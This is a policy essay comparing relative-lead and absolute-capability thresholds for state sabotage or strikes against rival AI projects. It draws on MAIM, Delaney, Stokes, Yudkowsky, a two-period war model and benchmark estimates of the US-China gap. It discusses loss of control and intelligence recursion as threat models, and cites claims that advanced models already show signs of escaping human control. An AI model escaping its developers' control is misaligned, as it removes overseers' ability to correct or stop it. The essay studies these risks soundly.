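# Relative lead or absolute capability as the threshold for preventive action on AI

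## The two thresholds and the terms needed to compare them

A state that fears a rival's work on artificial intelligence can threaten to stop it by corrupting the software, attacking the computers over a network, or bombing the buildings that house them. Since 2025, researchers and former officials have debated such threats as a way to keep any one country from gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state making such a threat has to decide whether it would act when a rival gets too far ahead or when anyone's AI becomes too dangerous, whoever is ahead.

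Suppose that state A leads state B by three months, and that both are close to fully automating AI research. A will get there within weeks, and B has a plan to disable A's main data centres. If B's rule is to act once a rival is more than a year ahead, B does nothing. If B's rule is instead to act once any project fully automates AI research, B carries out the plan within weeks.

In this example, A is the developing state, and B is the deterring state, which makes threats to restrain A's project. Real states would often play both roles at once.

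### Preventive action and deterrence

Preventive action is a state's use of sabotage, cyberattack or military force to stop a rival from gaining a capability, before any attack by that rival is imminent. Pre-emption responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent. Mueller and colleagues (2006), in *Striking First*, a study for the American research institute RAND, distinguish the two by motive. A pre-emptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. A preventive attacker wants to fight now rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. Their classic case of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and usually forbids preventive ones. Some legal scholars had proposed an exception for a state about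 to lose its last chance to forestall a threat, but the idea had not won wide acceptance by 2006.

Most of the debate about AI concerns the threat of preventive action, since a state whose threat works never has to carry it out. Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, breaks deterrence into its parts. The deterring state draws a line and threatens a response if the other party crosses it. It must be able to detect a crossing, and the other party must believe that it is able to respond and willing to accept the consequences. The line must also be placed so that nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing it. A response can work by denial, which makes the act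 likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. It can also work by punishment, which leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions after an invasion might. Mallory, in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018), also written for RAND, prefers denial wherever it is feasible, because punishment requires continuous coercion while denial gives the deterring state some control over the outcome.

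Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied this theory to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear stand-off. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals have a ladder of measures that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to broader hostilities, which can reach targets unrelated to AI. Sabotaging the project is denial, while the top of the ladder, as MIRI observes, is punishment. Escalating step by step gives the developing state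 a chance to back down. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for general readers, its proponents predict that MAIM will become the default regime. They also urge the United States to make clear that it will retaliate against any rival's destabilising AI project, and to expand its capacity for cyberattack.

The nuclear comparison can mislead because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on interference before a dangerous system exists. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same distinction but call the interference "preemption". They also argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. On the usual definitions, the interference is still preventive, because a half-trained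 AI system is not an attack in preparation. A state that sabotages one is acting on forecasts of both what the finished system could do and what its owners would do with it.

Whether the sabotage would work is a separate dispute. MIRI expects it to cause little more than delay, because developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy, and they can switch off machines under attack before the damage spreads. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects depend on data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily, on fragile chip supply chains, and on companies with lax security. They add that the threat is worth making even if it only slows a determined rival, since the rival must spend resources on protection. The choice of threshold affects how much this dispute matters, and explaining why requires stating the two rules exactly.

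### The two rules

A lead threshold triggers preventive action when one state's AI is ahead of its rivals' by more than a set amount. A capability threshold triggers it when any project reaches a set level of capability, regardless of how capable the others are. A combined threshold depends on both the size of the lead and the level of capability.

Let *a* be the capability of the leading state's AI and *b* the capability of its nearest rival's AI. Under a lead threshold with limit *L*, the deterring state acts against the leader when *a* − *b* > *L*. Under a capability threshold with limit *K*, it acts against the leader when *a* ≥ *K*, and also against the rival if *b* ≥ *K*. One form of combined threshold would require both *a* ≥ *K* and *a* − *b* > *L*. Measuring capability on a single scale is a simplification, because a project could be strong in one area and weak in another. Hendrycks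 and colleagues list three capabilities they regard as critical: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

Only the leader can cross a lead threshold, and it can do so without changing what it does. If A keeps working at its usual pace while B's project stalls, the gap widens until A crosses the threshold. A project can cross a capability threshold only by making progress itself, and several projects can cross the same one, including the deterring state's own. A government that would attack rivals at level *K* while taking its own project past *K* is protecting its lead rather than applying a capability threshold in the sense above, and its rivals will presumably notice.

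Delay also has different effects under the two thresholds. Suppose sabotage sets A back six months. Under a lead threshold that may be enough, since A's lead is back within the limit and B has had time to catch up. Under a capability threshold the delay only postpones A's crossing, and B must repeat the sabotage or use the time to secure something more durable, such as an inspection agreement. If MIRI is right that sabotage can only delay, that limitation is much more serious under a capability threshold. Neither threshold is useful if the deterring state cannot tell how advanced its rival's project is, a problem Jason Ross Arnold raises in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

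### Dominance, recursion and loss of control

A lead is alarming mainly because it might become a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting its way. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term more strictly, as complete world domination. It adds that the advantage depends on the holder's circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction. In the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but neither could dictate to the other because each feared retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might escape that restraint. It could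 develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

The opposite condition is near-peer parity, in which the leading states' AI capabilities are close enough that none can dominate the others. A and B are ordinarily at parity despite the three-month gap between them. Two states can be at parity whether their systems are harmless or very dangerous.

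An intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and development and design their own successors, could quickly upset parity. Engineers who use AI to write code and run experiments are still directing the work, so this does not count as a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible route to disaster, and they would make it the threshold for sabotage.

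The disaster in question is loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer stop. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, surveyed existing definitions and found that some implicitly include failures that already occur, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. It proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A government that based preventive action on the loosest definitions would have grounds to attack almost any serious AI project today, including its own. Only loss of control in the narrower sense, where developers can no longer stop the system, could conceivably justify force.

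### Where the rules disagree

Each rule looks at one quantity and ignores the other, which gives four cases.

| | Capability below the line | Capability above the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Small lead** | No action under either threshold | **Disagreement: parity in dangerous systems.** Action under the capability threshold only |
| **Large lead** | **Disagreement: a large lead in harmless systems.** Action under the lead threshold only | Action under both thresholds |

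Where the rules agree, a government loses little by picking the wrong one. Its choice matters in the two marked cells.

The first case is a large lead in harmless systems, where "harmless" means only that the systems fall below the capability line. They may still do a lot of damage in ordinary ways. Suppose A is two years ahead in AI that translates, writes software under supervision and manages supply chains, but nothing in its laboratories is near automating research. If B, the deterring state, has set a one-year limit, it would have to attack. The argument for attacking, which also underlies the proposed exception in international law, is that if B waits until the systems are dangerous, A may by then be strong enough to protect them. But states routinely tolerate large technological inferiority without going to war. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who favour threats of sabotage, describe many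 traditional military asymmetries as "costly but bearable". B would be starting a conflict over a bearable disadvantage because it guessed that the disadvantage would become something worse.

A and B start at parity, both with dangerous systems. The case for waiting is that neither can dominate the other, but this balance of power doesn't protect them from a system that neither controls. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control calls it a threat to human agency "regardless of which nation develops it". Hendrycks and Khoja say that even the allies of a state that began a recursion would have reason for grave concern. Allies have much less reason to fear domination by that state, so their concern would mostly be about the AI system itself.

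Parity might also be brief. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If A has a three-month lead and begins a recursion that does a decade's research in a year, ten times the old pace, while B continues at the old pace, then after *t* months the gap is 3 + 9*t* months of old-pace research. The gap reaches a one-year limit after one month. At a decade in a month, which is 120 times the old pace, it reaches the limit in a little over two days. B's lead threshold would then trigger the same attack as a capability threshold, but later, and B might not be able to wait safely. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, in which case a month might be tolerable. MIRI reports that others think a recursion could plausibly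 move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond.

All of this assumes that B measures the lead in research done. B could instead measure the lead as the calendar time it needs to reach A's present position. If B starts its own recursion three months after A and runs it at the same speed, the lead stays at three months and never triggers the lead threshold.

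## Deciding which danger the response should stop

A lead threshold that never triggers can be good or bad for B, depending on which danger B fears. If B fears that A will dominate it, staying three months behind while both states run recursions is a good outcome, because A never gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. The same outcome is very bad if B fears that somebody will lose control of an AI system, because two recursions are under way and B has committed itself to leaving both alone.

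Domination depends on how strong one state is relative to another, so a state that fears it should compare its capabilities with its rival's. Loss of control happens within a single project, and a second project adds another chance of it. If each of two projects has an independent 20% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 36%.

The danger of mass-casualty misuse also favours a threshold based on absolute capability. A terrorist group that wants an AI system's help in making a pathogen needs access to only one system that is good enough at virology, even if it is the second-best in the world. Parity makes this danger worse because thieves have more places to steal from. Bombing a data centre is a poor remedy once copies of the system have spread, so a threshold meant to prevent misuse has to trigger action before that happens.

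### A two-period example

A small model makes the difference between the first two fears exact. Suppose A and B both claim something worth 1 in each of two periods, and either can go to war over it. War does no damage, and the winner takes everything in both periods. B would win a war today with probability 0.6, so attacking now is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to B.

If B waits, A can try to keep the peace with concessions, but in the first period it can concede at most the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, B can count only on what it could win by fighting then. If A's AI project will have cut B's chance of winning to 0.1 by that time, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. This is less than the 1.2 B expects from attacking now, so B attacks. If the project will cut B's chance only to 0.3, waiting is worth up to 1.3, and B waits if A concedes at least 0.9 of the first period's prize. The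 break-even point is a chance of 0.2.

When B's chance will fall to 0.1, A could in principle satisfy B by promising it a bigger share later. But A will be strong by then, and nothing will make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives it as one reason states fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The example so far is a simplified version of their models, and it is the reasoning behind a lead threshold.

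AI may make such promises especially hard to keep. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers how the United States might reassure China that it would not use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. One possibility he raises is to instruct the AI systems themselves not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and finds it hard to imagine a weaker promise that would still bind the United States once its rivals could no longer put pressure on it.

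Without the shift in power, B's chance of winning stays at 0.6, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and B has no reason to attack. But if A's project has a probability *r* of causing a disaster between the two periods, and the disaster would destroy the second period's prize and do further damage worth 1 to B, then waiting is worth 1 + 0.6(1 − *r*) − *r* = 1.6 − 1.6*r*. Attacking is still worth 1.2 if it would end the project whoever won the war. B therefore attacks if *r* exceeds 0.25, even though it expects to lose no power.

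How A can reassure B also depends on which danger B fears. If B fears domination, A can reassure it by helping it keep up, but this does not reduce *r*. If B fears a disaster, A would have to stop the project or produce evidence that the project is safer than B thinks. A would presumably suffer from the disaster too, so if it continues, it either thinks the risk is lower than B does or expects gains that B will not share.

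Every war brings losses for the attacker, and a strike on a nuclear power's data centres could escalate to a nuclear exchange. The table shows how B's decision changes when attacking brings B a loss, measured in the same units as the prize.

| Cost to B of attacking | Attacks over lost power if its chance of winning will fall below | Attacks over a disaster if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 25% |
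| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 31% |
| 0.2 | never | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | never | 50% |

As the cost of war rises, B needs a bigger loss of power or a bigger risk of disaster to justify attacking. At a cost of 0.2, no loss of power is worth a war, but a large enough risk of disaster still is. At 1.2 or more, B should not attack for either reason. Disaster can justify war at a higher cost because it takes the second period's prize from B and does further damage, while domination can at worst take the prize. Someone who thinks living under a rival's rule is worse than losing the prize would choose different numbers.

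Expectations about the future have the opposite effect. If domination would be permanent, the second period should count for more than the first. If the second period is worth 5 and attacks are again free, B attacks when its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to below 0.52, or when the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. Much of the case for a tight lead threshold therefore depends on the belief that an AI-based advantage would last.

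Bombing A's data centres does nothing to make B's own project safer. Suppose B's project has an independent 20% chance of causing the same disaster and continues whatever the outcome of the war. A free attack is then worthwhile only if A's project carries a risk above about 31%, rather than 25%. If the two projects are equally risky, attacking never leaves B better off, whatever the level of risk, because at low risk there is little to prevent and at high risk B's own project will probably destroy whatever B wins. The threshold returns to 25% only if B also shuts down its own project. A government that fears loss of control therefore has a selfish reason to apply its capability threshold to its own project.

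### Which rule MAIM implies

The original case for MAIM relies on both dangers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's powerful AI puts other states' survival at risk whether the rival loses or keeps control of it. They conclude that superpowers will not accept "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which amounts to a threshold based on relative lead. But they single out an intelligence recursion as the activity to deter, and deterring that activity sets a threshold based on absolute capability.

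The two are compatible if a recursion is treated as the last warning before a large lead. Delaney and a colleague, Peter Wildeford, had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so it is doubtful that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that began a recursion could leap ahead to superintelligence however close its rivals had been. On this view the present gap is a poor guide to the future one, so a deterring state that fears a large gap should watch for a recursion.

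This makes the recursion line a stand-in for a lead threshold, and the difference between the two matters when two states begin recursions at about the same time. Most of the arguments that Hendrycks and Khoja give for sabotage, including the claim that it is self-defence, concern one state having superintelligence to itself, so they don't apply if its rival is running a recursion at the same pace. The argument from loss of control, which they make more briefly, applies to both recursions. They expect very little human oversight during a recursion, and they quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

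MAIM's authors make no exception for parity when they say what would justify disruption. They write that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is engineering the next generation autonomously, "disruption would clearly be warranted". The rule that MAIM implies is therefore best read as a capability threshold, although its authors argue for it mainly from the fear that one state will gain a lead. The word "rival" also leaves out the deterring state's own use of AI to build the next generation. MAIM's answer would have to be that deterrence is mutual, with each state stopping the other so that neither has to restrain itself. This works only while each can sabotage the other. If a state could protect its own data centres and still reach its rival's, deterrence would not limit what it built.

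Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the threshold has to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. This kind of ambiguity is about how far a rival can go in a known direction, and it may well deter. Ambiguity about which danger the deterring state fears is more harmful. If state B might attack state A because A is too far ahead, A should let B catch up. If B might attack because the technology is too dangerous, A should slow down, and helping B catch up could make things worse. If A cannot tell which danger B fears, it does not know how to avoid an attack.

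### Acting on the gap

Delaney comes closest to endorsing a pure lead threshold. He argues that the United States would not gain supremacy at any point by reaching superintelligence a week before China. "The gap in capabilities is what counts", and China would be unlikely to lose its place in the world if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's. He restates the prediction behind MAIM as three premises, with the United States as the developing state and China as the deterring one, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

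His first premise is that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He means that the Communist Party would lose power, or that China would cease to be a great power. He puts the probability of this premise at about 70%. A small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research, and if the resulting self-improvement took months or years, China would have time to see what was happening. But many influential people in China doubt that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. A superintelligent system might also fail to neutralise every nuclear weapon, since governments can keep their command systems off any network, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack.

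The second premise is that China will then act, through cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassination or strikes, and will delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 60%. China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, and governments will take large risks to protect their sovereignty. China might still hold back, most obviously because it fears retaliation, but also because it might expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models, in which case a decisive lead would never appear.

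Third, Delaney also gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI as part of a settlement. But hawks might prevail in Washington, or American developers might carry on in hardened or dispersed facilities.

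Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months, so on these estimates MAIM probably would not slow it by that much. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the premises affect each other, since China is less likely to act if it expects fierce American escalation.

One of his reasons for the first premise fits badly with the claim that the gap is decisive. He points out that a superintelligence that the United States could not control could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American domination. But the same system would be just as dangerous if China were only a week behind. To the extent that Chinese leaders fear this, keeping pace with the United States will not reassure them.

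Delaney's forecast is about the relative lead, but loss of control becomes central when he considers what should happen. He compares three outcomes: a war over AI that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not try to stop. Which is preferable depends on how terrible a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how one values a future shared with China against one dominated by the United States. He concludes that if a safe design is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing a slowdown would be imperative, even if it involved some strikes and some risk of escalation. This is an argument for acting on capability.

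A more prominent proposal combines the two considerations. It appears in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report divides the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its aftermath into four phases. AGI means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The report also describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China could gain or lose power, including loss of control. One of its recommendations is that the US government hold an exercise on when and how to intervene against a foreign AGI project.

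News coverage concentrated on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he observes that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. He is concerned with a narrower scenario than the headlines suggest, in which a surprise breakthrough takes China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States. In that event, he wants Washington to consider the feasibility of diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes, including strikes before China succeeds, and to weigh the risk of a general war. He advises officials to prepare these options but doesn't call for a commitment to use them.

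Stokes's condition requires both that China be at or near AGI and that it get there first. This combined threshold permits China no lead and would not restrain the United States at all. Although his report includes loss of control among its mechanisms, his case for strikes rests on the danger of the United States coming second. Anyone who is behind could use the same reasoning. The United States was some months ahead when Stokes wrote, so it was China that had reason to consider sabotage.

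AGI is a weak choice for the capability half of the condition. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who accept a good deal of ambiguity, give "AGI" as their example of a threshold too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations. A Chinese leader who wanted to avoid crossing Stokes's threshold would have trouble telling where it was.

### An early line for everyone

Those who most fear loss of control want the threshold set much earlier and applied to every country. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for this in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He expects that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die, whichever country builds it. He proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. To enforce it, he said, countries should be willing to destroy a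 rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war.

In the two-period example, Yudkowsky's position amounts to setting *r* close to 1. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, and B should attack at nearly any cost below 1.2. His conclusion depends on his estimate of the risk, so someone who puts that risk at 5% can accept his logic and still reject the airstrikes. Applying the ban to everyone also covers B's own project, whereas a threat aimed only at rivals does not.

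David Abecassis argues for an early line for a different reason in his April 2025 essay for MIRI on the conditions for deterrence. He objects to recursion as the trigger because it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take longer, but they add that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, inspections could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. The two sides disagree about how much warning there will be, but they are closer than their exchange suggests, since both would move the line earlier if they expected very little.

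MIRI's researchers have also drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research for all its members. These limits would not depend on the size of any member's lead.

An early line forbids systems that are harmless in themselves and might be very useful, and enforcing it could mean using force against a country whose AI has harmed nobody. The argument for drawing it anyway is that *r* in the example is the risk B runs by waiting, which can be high even when the current system is safe. If B could be sure of a later chance to intervene, it should wait, so the case for an early line depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that later will be too late.

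### Doubts about racing and about a decisive moment

In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject the choice between falling behind and striking first. They argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also show why racing is a mistake. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to go to war to prevent it. A system that powerful could also escape its developers' control, and haste makes this more likely. Even a successful American project would concentrate enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman think each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, and they recommend cooperation with means to verify it.

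Katzke and Futerman address their argument to the state developing the AI, but it also matters to the state trying to deter it. The most alarming forecasts of domination and of loss of control assume the same kind of system. A government that takes the first danger seriously enough to consider bombing a data centre cannot easily dismiss the second, so it has a reason to care about absolute capability even if it worries only about a rival's lead. It could avoid this conclusion by holding that superintelligence will be both overwhelmingly powerful and easy to control, but it would need to explain why.

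Others question the premise of the lead threshold. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argued in 2026 against expecting any single decisive moment in the competition over AI. If he is right, B's chance of winning never falls sharply from one period to the next, and the commitment problem is much weaker. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation itself is dangerous, because states that believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage will race for it, whether or not the belief is true. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the United States and its AI industry resilient rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

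In the example, resilience means raising B's later chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.3, which is enough to make waiting better than attacking. B can do this without A's permission. Resilience is much less useful against a disaster, unless B can also protect itself from an escaped AI system or a pathogen designed with AI. Gradual progress does not reassure someone who fears loss of control, since a system can become dangerous gradually.

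### What governments say they fear

American policy on AI has mostly reflected the fear of domination. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, describes how this view spread among senior Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT. They came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. On this view, the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. In practice, this meant restricting China's access to advanced chips, a measure well short of preventive action. But the goal was to preserve a lead, which did not imply that the United States should stop at any particular level of capability.

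The British government has recently warned of the other danger. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement issued on 30 November, reports that Andy Burnham, speaking to a House of Commons committee, called for all nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, an article for Politics.co.uk, quotes the prime minister's warning of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, which is very nearly the definition of an intelligence recursion.

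According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham told a committee of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. This was misuse, though far less serious than an attack causing mass casualties. These concerns are about what AI can do and do not depend on which country is ahead. The principle of human control would apply to British and American projects as much as to Chinese ones. Burnham hopes to secure it through a G20 agreement in 2027, without threatening force.

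Similar language appeared in China in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Its publication in a party journal shows that the fear of losing control is respectable in Beijing, though it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

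Neither government's statements reliably show which threshold it uses. A country that is behind has a strong reason to warn of uncontrolled AI, because a general slowdown would hold back the leader most, though its officials may also believe the warning. Better evidence would be a government's willingness to stop its own developers at the same level of capability at which it would act against a rival's. Without that evidence, the state developing the AI has to consider that its rival's talk of human control may really be about the lead.

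## Measuring a lead and measuring a capability

A government that knows which danger it fears still has to find out whether anyone has crossed its threshold. For a lead threshold, the natural first measure is the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models. Estimates of that gap published in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to a year.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

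Most estimates of a lead count the months since the leader first reached the follower's current level. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used this method in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

The method comes from exam scoring. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)). It then fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. On CAISI's scale, 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 succeeds more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

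Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The estimates diverged in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared it with earlier American models and found it about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and about five months behind on the ECI, for which only preliminary results existed. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

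| Source | Date | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best models on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's own tests | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | About 5 months |

Commentators also disagreed about the size of the lead. American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut it to three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed six months and ruled out anything under four. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's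 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Much of the disagreement is about what to test. DeepSeek V4 looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, and included some that no developer could have practised on. Easy tests also make a gap look smaller. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% in one mathematics competition, but CAISI put it at 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of hard hacking challenges. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026, which is therefore compatible with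 a lead of many months.

Kimi K3 was just as uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it took first place in a ranking of web-page coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the latest leading models at cyberattack. A state that fears cyberweapons should care much more about the cyberattack results than about the coding ranking. If it announces a 12-month limit without naming the test, its rival could reasonably believe itself well inside the limit while the deterring state prepares to attack.

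### Unreleased models and borrowed progress

These figures all compare models that outsiders can use, and a company can keep a finished model to itself. Anthropic's staff had some version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities was unsettled. OpenAI has since released one of those models, GPT-6. More thorough safety testing in America might delay releases by another month.

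The true gap is the public gap plus the difference between the two sides' delays. If A's companies hold finished models for four months before release and B's for one, a public gap of five months means a real gap of eight. A deterring state that relied on public models would then act too late. If it guessed at the delays to correct for this, it could just as easily act against a lead that didn't exist.

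Some of the follower's progress may also depend on the leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The paper uses this division to ask whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, which is also a question for anyone planning sabotage. If B learns a lot from A's models, setting A back six months also slows B, so the gap closes by less than six months.

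### Chips and actual use

Comparing models leaves out how many copies each side can run. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a human, copied 10,000 times. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only 1,000 copies. Any index of model quality would rate the two states equal, although one has ten times as many AI researchers. Partly for this reason, scaling01 thinks the published gaps understate the American lead.

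Computing power can be tracked because large data centres are visible from satellites and chips pass through a few factories. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. But that correlation covers models of very different sizes, so it is little help in telling which of two similar projects is three months ahead. Counting chips is better for working out who could be near a dangerous capability than for measuring a narrow lead.

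Military and economic use of AI is the measure closest to what a state afraid of domination cares about. A CNAS report, which the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) carried in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), put China three to 12 months behind the United States. It judged that leading Chinese models could already help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment. A model does not threaten anyone until somebody uses it, but preventive action is supposed to come before then, and evidence of use arrives later than other measures of a lead.

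### Why a month is an unstable unit

The pace of AI progress varies. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. For non-reasoning models, the rise was six points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months of progress at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one.

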